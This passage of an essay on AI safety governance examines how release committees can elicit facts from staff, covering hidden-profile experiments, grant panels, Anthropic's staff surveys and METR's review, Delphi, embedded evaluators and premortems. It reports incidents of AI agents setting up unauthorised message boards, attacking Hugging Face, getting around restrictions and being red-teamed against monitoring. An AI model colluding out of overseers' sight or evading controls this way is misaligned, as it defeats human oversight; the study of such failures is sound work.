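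Written submissions also make people compete for reading time instead of speaking time. If six members submit five pages each, every member has 25 pages to read on top of the official reports, and 20 engineers could add another 100. Somebody has to shorten all this, and that person can leave out the writers' doubts, just as managers do when they summarize.

### Committing to a view too early

Another argument for written submissions is that they commit reviewers to a view before others can influence it. A reviewer who has written that she would delay the release will find it harder to go along with a chair who wants to proceed. This protects the committee against herding, but it also commits her before she has heard what her colleagues know.

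Faulmüller and colleagues, whose students rarely changed their minds after choosing a candidate from one misleading list, found a similar result in another experiment. Students read some of the facts about three candidates, stated a preference and then read an invented discussion in which every fact came up. The full set of facts favoured candidate A. Some students had begun with facts that favoured C, while the facts that their imaginary colleagues confirmed mostly favoured B. Of these students, 58% stayed with C and only 23% switched to A. Those who stayed with C were not simply following the group, since the facts it confirmed mostly supported B.

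People can make worse decisions when they learn what their colleagues prefer. In *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) gave participants in three experiments part of the information about a decision. They told only some participants what the other group members supposedly preferred, then gave everyone the information those members held. Participants who had not been told the preferences were more likely to solve the hidden profile.

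The harm seems to arise because participants who knew the others' preferences paid less attention to the new facts. A memory test supported this explanation, according to Jarrett (2010) in *Don’t start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt ruled out two other explanations, that people were defending their position and that the preferences simply gave them more to read. The harm occurred even when one of the other members favoured the right option. In a fourth experiment, 180 students discussed three job candidates face to face in groups of three, with the same result.

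Mojzisch told the British Psychological Society's digest that 90% of group discussions start with members exchanging their preferences, though Jarrett's article does not give a source for the figure. If it is even roughly right, a company that collects and circulates votes before a meeting is just moving forward an exchange that would probably have opened the discussion anyway.

A committee can collect facts from its members in writing and share them before anyone states a preference. In the study by Faulmüller and colleagues, all five groups whose members had each read every fact before stating a preference chose the best candidate, compared with one in 15 of the groups that started with partial lists. Five groups is a tiny sample, and the researchers gave them a complete, tidy list, which no committee will ever have. Still, a company that collects facts in advance would be aiming for roughly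 the same conditions.

### What a record is good for

A dated submission also leaves a record of who knew what, and when. OpenAI has not said whom its staff told in May 2026 about the agents' message board. A written submission would let investigators look that up. It would also preserve the engineer's own words, so a committee member who doubts a manager's summary could check it against the original.

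But people can ignore written warnings too. Linda Ham had Lambert Austin's "NO" in writing before Columbia's re-entry, and OpenAI executives had emails from two employees about monitoring. A written record mostly helps afterwards, unless someone is required to answer each submission.

Written submissions may make people more guarded, as the transcripts seem to have done with newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee. A company can encourage engineers to write down hunches by giving the form a section for unconfirmed observations, but it can't honestly promise that a court will never see them.

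### The nominal group technique

The nominal group technique, which André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed around 1970, is the best-known procedure that starts with writing. Members first write down their ideas silently and alone. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time while someone lists them where everybody can see, and the group goes through the list to clarify each item. Finally, each member ranks the items privately and the group adds up the rankings.

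In 1974, Van de Ven and Delbecq reported that groups using the technique produced more ideas than groups that simply talked. This suggests the technique could help a committee list more possible dangers. It is weaker evidence that the committee would make the right decision, since the groups in Dennis's experiment also had plenty of information and mostly chose wrongly.

There is better evidence for the listing step of the technique. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* (Voigtlaender, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2009), a study of hidden profiles, found that people who listed and organised all the information about each option were more likely than those who did not to identify the best and worst options. Sorting the facts further, into good and bad or new and familiar, made no difference, so a plain list arranged by option may be enough. But the study measured individual decisions,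 so it does not show that a list would still help in a meeting where five colleagues want to release the model.

The silent writing also has some support. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a popular summary of the research, reports that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. That would raise p in the sampling formula for the facts a committee is missing, even if nobody read what the members had written.

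For safety review, members would need to write down facts and how they know them. If the chair asks for "ideas", a reviewer could submit a judgment, such as "release with extra monitoring", instead of facts.

### Preliminary scores on grant panels

Most of these experiments used students, but grant funders have collected experts' judgments before meetings for decades and can compare them with the final result. Martin and colleagues examined 1,395 applications that NIH panels discussed in one round in 2009. Three reviewers independently scored each application from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). At the meeting, they read out their scores, the panel discussed the application, and all the members then scored it privately.

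The average early score had a correlation of 0.78 with the final one, and 80% of final scores fell within the range that the three reviewers had set in advance. We can't tell from these figures whether the early scores influenced the other members, because a strong application would get good scores before and after a discussion even without such influence. The rules also kept the scores close together by requiring members to tell the panel if they wanted to score more than half a point outside the reviewers' range. To measure the influence of the early scores, the NIH would have to hide them from some panels and compare the results.

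The discussion sometimes changed scores considerably, moving one application from 2.60 to 1.43 and another from 1.70 to 2.90. Martin and colleagues judged that the change was large enough to affect funding in about 13% of cases.

Figures like this can understate the importance of discussion. Bieri, Roser and colleagues (2021), in *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, studied 134 applications to the Swiss National Science Foundation and found that two reviewers' early scores alone would have produced the official outcome 87% of the time. But the foundation had settled half of the applications on those scores without discussion, so they were bound to match. Among the 67 that panels discussed, the match was 73%, compared with about 50% if the same number of awards had been made at random. Discussion therefore changed the outcome for roughly a quarter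 of the applications that were in doubt.

It is much less clear that the changes were improvements. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes an experiment in which four panels scored the same applications. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement among individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Discussion had brought each panel to a different consensus. In a UW–Madison news article, Pier asked whether it would be better for the reviewers not to meet.

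Other funders have had less trouble. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found that reviewers for a European Union grant scheme mostly agreed before they met and that their consensus scores stayed close to their independent ones. The applications were generally strong, which may have made agreement easier.

Reviewers generally think well of discussion. Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, surveyed 671 recent panel members, and 70% found discussion useful for clarifying differences of opinion. Some harshly criticized colleagues who had not been assigned to the application. One wrote that "people just decide which of the assigned reviewers they like more" and vote with them. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists invited answered the survey, so it may overrepresent people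 with strong feelings.

For an AI company, the main weakness of all this evidence is that grant reviewers read the same application. They differ in expertise and taste, but each knows few facts that the others don't. The grant panels can therefore show what happens to judgments submitted before a meeting, but they provide little evidence about what happens to facts submitted then. The case for skipping the meeting is much weaker for a committee whose members each know something different.

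Adding new participants to a panel may change its results more than further discussion among existing members. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes a funder that added patients and other stakeholders to its panels for a second phase of scoring. Only 13 of the top 25 proposals after that phase had been in the top 25 before it. The funder had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from scoring the proposals twice.

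### What forms and templates leave out

A company that wants facts before the meeting will probably send out a form. Forms work well for the questions on them, because nobody can forget to ask and staff have to answer even when the answer is awkward. They work poorly for information that the questions don't cover.

Suppose staff make written submissions on a form whose questions cover half of all relevant facts. Without the form, they report 40% of all relevant facts. With it, they report 90% of the facts it covers but only 20% of the rest, because they assume the questions cover everything the committee wants. The overall rate rises to 55%, so the company will reasonably think the form is a success, even though staff now report facts outside its questions half as often. These numbers are invented, and a form might not discourage other reports at all. If it does, the committee will hear less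 about the risks that the company didn't think of when it wrote the questions and probably doesn't test for either.

A submission form can be complete and still omit a risk. A template listing the tests OpenAI planned for its GPT-4o update would have been fully filled in, but it would not have included a test for sycophancy.

An answer of "no known problems" might mean that a team looked for a week and found nothing, or that it didn't look. The committee can tell which if the form also requires a sentence on how the team checked.

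*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) proposed a questionnaire of this kind for AI companies. Before a company published important research or shared a model, a team of researchers would answer questions about possible misuse, the effect on catastrophic risks and on competition between companies, and alternatives to full disclosure. The company's leaders would read the answers. A review board might also read them and recommend going ahead, holding back or sharing only part of the work. The board would have at least one member each from the technical safety, governance and security teams.

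Wasil and colleagues point to medicine, where reviews have found that checklists help staff detect safety risks, communicate better and avoid fatal complications. They add that checklists seem to work best where safety-minded staff already have good relationships with leaders. Surgeons also mostly know what can go wrong, so a checklist can remind them to count the sponges, but people assessing a new AI model may not know which risks to check for.

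Wasil and colleagues partly acknowledge this difficulty. They warn that questionnaires can create a false sense of safety, that researchers may fill them in as a formality, and that people may use the answers to justify a decision they have already made. The last risk is greatest when researchers fill in the form after finishing the work, so Wasil and colleagues want them to approach the board early, particularly before a large training run, while it is still easy to change course.

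A board could handle the volume under their proposal at the time, because they expected it to fully review three to ten major decisions, based on how much the companies were publishing. An open invitation to every engineer would bring in far more material, so the board would need someone to sort it.

It also matters who fills in the form. The researchers on a project know it best, but they usually want it to go ahead, and they may never have heard about a strange result in another team's coding test. OpenAI's Capabilities Report has a space for noteworthy observations, which works like an open question at the end of a form, but this space would be more useful if other teams had to fill it in too.

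### A design that follows the evidence

Together, the evidence favours collecting facts early and judgments late. A committee could do it like this:

1. About a week before the meeting, the chair asks members and several teams outside the committee for facts that bear on the decision, without recommendations. Reassuring facts count too, such as the news that an alarming test was broken. Each entry includes how the writer knows it, and the form ends with an open question about anything the other questions missed.
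2. Someone with no stake in the release date combines the entries into one list, arranged by the risk they concern, and keeps the originals for anyone who wants to check.
3. Members get this list together with the official test results, and read both before they write down a judgment. The judgments stay private.
4. The meeting goes through the facts before anyone argues for or against release, and members then vote at the same time.

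Sending the list and the official test results together may matter a lot. If the results arrive on Monday and the list on Thursday, members have three days to decide that the model looks fine before they see the list. Students who read three lists at once did far better than those who chose after reading the first.

The order of facts and judgments has the strongest support, though nearly all of it comes from experiments in which students chose between invented candidates. Asking outside teams is a reasonable response to what happened at OpenAI and NASA, but the experiments did not test it. The committee can't wait a week to discuss a risk that develops overnight, so the chair would need a shorter version, perhaps with an hour for writing and reading before the discussion starts.

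None of this evidence comes from an AI company's committee, and real releases are too rare to provide such evidence quickly. A company could instead take a few old cases whose outcomes it knows, divide the facts among employees who weren't involved, and have some panels submit facts first and others submit votes first. If votes-first panels got the right answer 20% of the time and facts-first panels 50%, the company would need about 39 panels of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three people on each panel, the test would require 234 employees for an afternoon. The company should also include cases in which the model turned out to be safe, because a procedure that brings out more worrying facts could also lead panels to block safe models more often.

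## Asking staff directly what they know

Hotlines, reports and forms all depend on employees deciding that what they know is worth passing on. An engineer who saw a model get around a restriction during an unrelated coding test may decide it isn't worth reporting, or may never hear that a committee is reviewing the model. A company can address this through elicitation, which means using a set method to ask people what they know or believe instead of waiting for them to volunteer it.

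A questioner or a form can ask for facts ("What have you seen the model do?") or for judgments ("How likely is it that the model is dangerous?"). The engineer could answer the first question by describing the coding test, and the committee could then check the logs. An honest answer to the second might be "about 5%", from which the committee would learn nothing about the coding test.

The wording of a factual question can strongly affect whether people disclose a problem. In an experiment by Minson, Ruedy and Schweitzer, *There Is Such a Thing as a Stupid Question* (2012), participants played the seller of a music player that had crashed twice and lost its owner's music. Only 8% mentioned the crashes when the buyer asked what they could say about the player, compared with 61% when the buyer suggested that it had no problems and 89% when the buyer asked what problems it had. Most engineers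 lack a seller's obvious reason to hide a fault, so the gap may be smaller inside a company. Still, "What problems have you seen?" is probably a better question than "Is there anything else?", even though it will bring in more trivial complaints.

### Anthropic's surveys of its own staff

Anthropic has surveyed its staff about the risk that a model could do AI research by itself and so speed up AI progress dangerously. It publishes the results in system cards, the documents on testing and risk that accompany its models. The surveys became important because the models had begun to pass most of the automated tests that Anthropic used to rule this ability out.

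Anthropic's tests of autonomy for the November 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 system card included an "internal model use survey" of 18 technical staff, most of them among the heaviest users of its coding tool. None thought the model could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job at the company, though two considered it close, with caveats. The median respondent felt twice as productive with the model.

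The next survey, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, is the best documented, because outsiders saw the questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the answers of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The review does not explain how Anthropic chose the 16, and METR asks the company to describe more fully what access they had to the model and for how long.

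Eleven of the 16 participants picked the most reassuring answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic directly messaged the five who had picked other answers, and afterwards reported that these five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Its risk report then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

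The answer options were a bigger problem than the five dissenters. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model would soon replace a junior colleague, they would all have chosen the reassuring answer, and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result. But a 40% chance of crossing a danger threshold is not very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely" (below 1%), or letting people write in any percentage.

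Following up only with the people who gave alarming answers also biases the result, even if nobody pressures them. Suppose 12 of 16 employees think a model falls short, which is the reassuring answer, four think it doesn't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question. At first, ten people give reassuring answers and six give alarming ones. If the company talks only to the six, it corrects the three who gave an alarming answer by mistake but misses the one who gave a reassuring answer by mistake, so it counts three alarming answers instead of four. METR saw summaries of Anthropic's follow-ups and had no reason to think that they put strong pressure on anyone, but talking to all 16 employees would have removed the bias from following up selectively.

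METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the months in which people had used the model without any credible report of it automating a field of research. It thought the survey provided little evidence. The people who approved the model in February didn't have those months of experience.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, supports its conclusion with internal measures of the pace of development, which did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling. It also cites external testing. This is probably an improvement on asking staff, since people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

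Staff's answers also depend on exactly what they are asked to estimate. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees told METR in interviews and informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Over the same period, Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right because they measure different things, but a committee that had only the productivity figure would badly misjudge how much faster the models were improving.

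### The respondents' stake in the answer

Anthropic opened the Opus 4.6 survey by telling staff that it was "one of our main inputs" on whether the model needed the fourth level on the company's safety scale. It also labelled the key table as covering abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. So respondents knew which answer would cause trouble. Under Anthropic's own rules, less confidence about the model's limits would have required a more comprehensive risk report, and could also have meant more safeguards and a later release.

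Employees of AI companies often own shares in them. Anthropic's *Announcements* show that the company began marketing its shares to investors on November 10, 2026, ahead of a planned stock market listing. If it surveys its staff now, it is asking people whether to slow down a business that may soon make them rich.

The bias could also go in the opposite direction. Many people join Anthropic because they worry about AI, and some might welcome a reason for stricter safeguards. Heavy users may be fond of the model. Nobody seems to have measured which of these effects is larger. Asking more people would not reveal it, because 1,600 employees with the same stake would only give a more precise estimate with the same bias.

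Factual questions are less prone to this problem. An employee can lower an estimate from 60% to 40% without noticing, but would have to lie to deny having watched a model do a week of research unaided. A company that wants to know whether a model can replace a junior researcher could therefore ask each employee to list the three longest pieces of work they have given it and what went wrong.

### What 16 people can and cannot tell a company

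Sixteen is a respectable number for an estimate. If people's guesses vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of 16 guesses has a standard error of only 5 points. Sixteen is far too few to find a rare fact. If a fraction f of staff hold a fact, a random sample of n people includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Anthropic has shown that it can survey more people. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the company, which then had about 3,000 employees, questioned 132 engineers and held 53 interviews for a study of how AI was changing their work. The table compares samples of both sizes. The last column is for a company of 3,000 people that never asks the same person twice.

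| Share of staff who hold the fact | Chance that 16 people include a holder | Chance that 132 people do | People to ask for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.999 | 58 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.73 | 285 |
| 0.1% | 0.016 | 0.12 | 1,900 |

These figures are slightly too high, because a holder who is asked may still not mention the fact. If each holder mentions it with probability 0.7, the chance in the top left cell falls from 0.56 to 0.43.

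The bottom row, one in a thousand, matters most for safety review. At a company of 3,000, that is three people, about as many as might have seen a strange run or handled an odd alert. A company that interviews 16 randomly chosen employees and hears nothing alarming has learned almost nothing about such facts.

### Whether to ask a few people or everyone

Random sampling is a poor method when the company has a rough idea of who would know a fact. Suppose the three employees who know it all work on the 30-person team that runs the hacking tests. Asking 30 random employees would reach at least one of them about 3% of the time, while asking the whole team would reach all three.

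In July 2026, before restarting the hacking tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's leaders could have asked everyone who had recently handled an alert from those tests what the agents had been doing. The on-call responders from late June knew about the agents' message board and could have answered in a minute.

When a question needs expertise, the people closest to the work are the right people to ask. Someone who has used a model every day for a month can describe where it fails, while most of the sales team can't. But the people closest to the work share habits and assumptions, and may have stopped noticing behaviour that would alarm a newcomer.

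Asking everyone makes sense when the committee doesn't know who might have seen a problem. Our engineer's coding test had nothing to do with the model's safety evaluation, so a committee that interviewed only the evaluation team would miss it. Asking all 3,000 employees "Have you seen this model get around a restriction?" would take about 250 hours of staff time at five minutes each. If three people had seen it and each had an independent 70% chance of replying, the committee would have a 97% chance of hearing about it. If another 2% of staff reported something harmless, the committee would also have 60 false leads to check. That seems reasonable before a major release but not every week, when people would soon answer "no" without thinking.

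It takes less effort to start with the people closest to the work and end each interview by asking who else has seen something odd. This can lead interviewers to the engineer through a friend on the evaluation team, but it will miss anyone who has told nobody. Letting employees answer anonymously would help with those who are afraid to speak.

### Delphi and IDEA

When a committee needs a judgment, such as the chance that a safeguard fails within a year, the Delphi method can work better than a one-off survey. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed it in the 1950s for questions that data could not settle. A coordinator sends the same questions to a panel of experts, who answer privately and never meet. The coordinator then sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the range that covers the middle half of the answers,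 and asks the people outside that range to explain their answers. Everyone reads the explanations and answers again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much, and the final median becomes the group's estimate.

In an early Delphi exercise that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers differed by a factor of 100, but after five questionnaires they differed by a factor of about two. Nobody knew the true answer, so the exercise doesn't show whether the estimates became more accurate as they converged.

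Later studies used questions with known answers. Rowe and Wright reviewed them in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999) and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured methods, so using some structure may matter more than which structured method is used.

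The IDEA protocol, which Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed in Australia, keeps Delphi's private estimates but lets the experts talk. Its name comes from its four steps:

1. Investigate. Each expert studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, then states how confident they are that the truth lies within that range.
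2. Discuss. A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates without names. The experts compare evidence, explain why they differ and clear up misunderstandings about the question. They don't have to agree.
3. Estimate. Each expert privately gives a second set of numbers.
4. Aggregate. The facilitator combines these, usually by taking a plain average.

*Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) tested the protocol on 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The 76 participants worked in eight groups and were scored once the events had happened. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and the second round improved both. The protocol's second step would have helped Anthropic, which partly attributed the five alarming answers to people having understood the threshold differently.

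Both methods start by asking for an estimate, which could be a problem because students in the experiments who chose a candidate early stuck with the wrong one. Starting this way probably did little harm in the reef study, where participants could look up much the same public evidence. On a committee whose members each know something different, members should share their facts before anyone gives an estimate.

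### How an average can hide a decisive fact

Averaging works well for estimates because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose a system has 30 vulnerabilities, and three experts guess 10, 20 and 45. Their guesses are off by 15 on average, but the average of their guesses is 25, which is off by only 5.

Averaging estimates works badly when one person has decisive evidence that the others lack. Suppose 15 employees put the chance that a model will steal passwords at 2%, and a sixteenth, who has seen it steal one, puts it at 90%. The average is 7.5%, and the median is 2%, as it would be without the sixteenth employee's answer. If the others had heard what that employee saw, they would all have answered close to 90%.

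Delphi and IDEA both guard against this by having people explain unusual answers to the rest of the group. In Anthropic's February follow-up, by contrast, the company contacted the five people with unusual answers, but METR describes no step in which the other 11 heard the five people's reasons. The five may well have misread the question, but a company that always treats disagreement as a misunderstanding will eventually talk someone out of a correct warning.

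A committee should never accept an average without seeing every individual estimate and the reasons for the highest and lowest. A separate question about what each person has observed would make the committee less likely to miss a fact that a percentage can't convey.

### Outsiders who spent six days at OpenAI

Employees may find it easier to talk to someone who doesn't decide their promotions, and an outsider may ask about things that insiders have stopped noticing. But outsiders don't know whom to ask, and they depend on the company for access.

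After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes three visits between July 29 and August 16. The investigators' repeated questions improved the evidence. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but it invited them back to settle questions about how it had put together their data, and then to provide about 1,200 agent transcripts in place of the original 285 or so.

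The investigators also spoke to nine researchers in some depth and learned facts that they could not have found in the July transcripts. Several said that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. One noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they collaborated in July. Both facts are relevant to whether the attack was a freak event. But the agreed scope excluded earlier incidents in training, and METR did not investigate either point further.

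OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information from the published report, although METR could indicate whether the redactions removed anything important. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators. These concerns affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

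Some readers complained that OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation while controlling its terms. They wanted something more like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and can demand evidence without the airline's consent. Outside evaluators of AI companies often get limited access, information and time, which makes their findings less reliable (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). METR had published a proposal for outside investigations on July 28, the day before the first visit. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents.

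The complaint is fair, but it applies more to what the public can learn than to what OpenAI can. The investigators' private report to the company contained over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, while OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. A committee inside OpenAI could have read the private report and sent someone back to ask the nine researchers about May.

Asking staff cannot uncover problems that none of them know about, but testing a system directly can. METR's *Updates* list an exercise in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They discovered a number of new vulnerabilities, which interviews would not have revealed if OpenAI's staff hadn't yet found them.

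### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since acted quite differently.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It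 can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. This is a clear improvement on the review of the Opus 4.6 survey, which Anthropic had the right to block, though it did not do so.

METR is the only organisation with this level of access. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need the company's approval to publish.

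OpenAI's version began on November 16 with four organisations, which have separate assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR has two assignments on alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

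thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under a voluntary White House accord and did not mention the promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, objected that the company was treating auditors as contractors hired for specific tasks, as reported in Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on reporting by NPR. OpenAI's defence was that the industry has no established standards for this kind of evaluation.

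The main difference for finding unshared facts is which employees may talk to the assessors. At Anthropic, any employee can tell METR about anything outside a few excluded subjects. OpenAI lets its assessors talk to the people responsible for the work they are assessing, but restricts their contact with anyone not on its approved list. That should be enough to check a claim about a training run, but our engineer would be on the list only if somebody at OpenAI had already guessed that the coding test mattered. OpenAI could easily fix this by letting any employee approach an assessor about the subject of an assignment.

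There are no published results yet from OpenAI's programme, but METR's work at Anthropic has already led to a disagreement. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached a line it had drawn for itself, the point where AI makes two years of progress possible in one. It then gave METR 11 weeks to examine the claim, with internal data and staff interviews (some of this came before the October arrangement). METR concluded that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

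Taken literally, those figures mean that AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. That is just below the threshold, but the uncertainty is much too large to tell whether Anthropic had crossed it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought that it already had. Anthropic may have been right in August, since it finished training more capable models in the following two months.

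Outsiders can't judge this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, including the majority of the evidence that METR found most convincing. The people who decide on Anthropic's next release should be able to judge it, since the company has the full version.

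## Prompting missing facts and disagreement during the meeting

A chair who suspects that the committee is missing something can do more than ask for other comments at the end. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe are meeting again. All three favour releasing the model, and each knows two worrying facts that the others don't. The chair could try any of four methods:

- A facilitator manages the discussion without deciding for the group. He might notice that Chloe has hardly spoken and ask what she has seen the model do.
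- A devil's advocate argues a view that he may not hold. The chair could ask Ben to make the case against release, even though he favours it.
- A genuine dissenter argues a view that she does hold. Chloe would be one if the odd coding test had convinced her that the release should wait.
- A premortem asks everyone to assume that the decision has already failed and to explain why. The chair might say that it is next spring, the model has caused a serious accident, and each member has five minutes to write down how it happened.

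A facilitator can ask for facts directly. Dissent and premortems bring out missing facts only if people use those facts to support their arguments.

### Groups with a real dissenter

The best evidence on genuine dissent comes from a 2006 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues. Students played an airline's selection committee and chose one of four pilots, each described by ten attributes. The best pilot had seven good attributes and three bad ones, while the other three pilots each had four good and six bad. But the information each student received made the three weaker pilots look better. The researchers asked the students which pilot they preferred, then put them in groups of three based on their answers.

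| Members' preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best pilot |
|---|---|
| All favoured the same wrong pilot | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody favoured the best pilot | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one member favoured the best pilot | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All had every fact from the start | 19 of 19 (100%) |

About 43% of groups chose the best pilot, whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

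Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One group of like-minded students mentioned no facts and stopped after comparing preferences and finding that they matched. Further analysis suggested that disagreement helped mainly because it led groups to talk more about the best pilot.

A release decision often has only two main options, release or wait. If most reviewers wrongly favour release, anyone who wants to wait already favours the right option, so the 62% figure is probably more relevant than the 26%. But if the model is safe, the dissenter is wrong, and the experiment had no groups in which two members rightly agreed and a third wrongly objected. It therefore can't show how often a mistaken dissenter would persuade a committee to block a safe model. The students who favoured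 the best pilot from the start may also have been better judges than the others.

A company can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but it could poll members before the meeting and invite somebody with a different view. However, people who state a view early tend to stick to it, so it would probably be better to choose members whose work gives them different expectations, such as someone who handles incidents after a release.

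### Assigning someone to disagree

If everyone agrees, the chair can ask a member to play devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews that found that this and similar techniques improve group decisions. They warn that some of the benefit may come from the structure these techniques add to a discussion.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared real and assigned dissent in an experiment with 201 employees and managers. In some groups of three, all the members favoured the same option, while in others they were split. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to reduce the groups' bias towards information that supported the option they favoured. However, the experiment measured what groups wanted to read, and reading more widely doesn't guarantee a good decision.

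Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers also found, in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), that a person who really disagreed led others to think of more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate did.

Bayes' rule suggests one reason. If Chloe objects because she is worried, her objection counts as evidence of danger, since she is more likely to object when the model is dangerous than when it is safe. But if Ben objects because the chair told him to, he would have objected to any model, so only the facts he mentions can count as evidence.

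But the role does give Ben a reason to mention those facts. In the earlier calculation, where each reviewer mentioned each fact with probability 0.3, Ana had only an 8% chance of hearing the three extra worrying facts she needed to change her mind. If Ben, as devil's advocate, mentions both of his, Ana needs only one of Chloe's two, and her chance of hearing at least one is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. Chloe has the same chance, since she needs only one of Ana's. The role doesn't help Ben hear the others' facts, so the chair might give each member a turn in it.

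This benefit depends on Ben using what only he knows. If he just repeats the weaknesses listed in the official report, the committee will hear a case against release but learn nothing new, and may be more confident than it should be.

### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the premortem in a 2007 article in Harvard Business Review. The method is appealing partly because everyone must think of reasons for failure, so a reviewer with a private doubt can raise it without opposing a colleague or seeming disloyal.

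The experimental evidence for premortems is thin, and people often overstate it. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome, citing *Back to the Future* (1989) by Deborah Mitchell, J. Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. The researchers asked people to explain various events, and people gave more reasons when told that an event was certain than when told it was only possible. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. The researchers studied the number and kind of reasons but did not test whether they were correct. A premortem should therefore produce a longer list of possible dangers, but some of the extra items may not be real dangers.

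Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem itself in 2010 by asking 178 people to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others used methods such as listing pros and cons. The premortem lowered confidence in the plan the most, but the experiment couldn't show whether it had corrected overconfidence or made people doubt a good plan.

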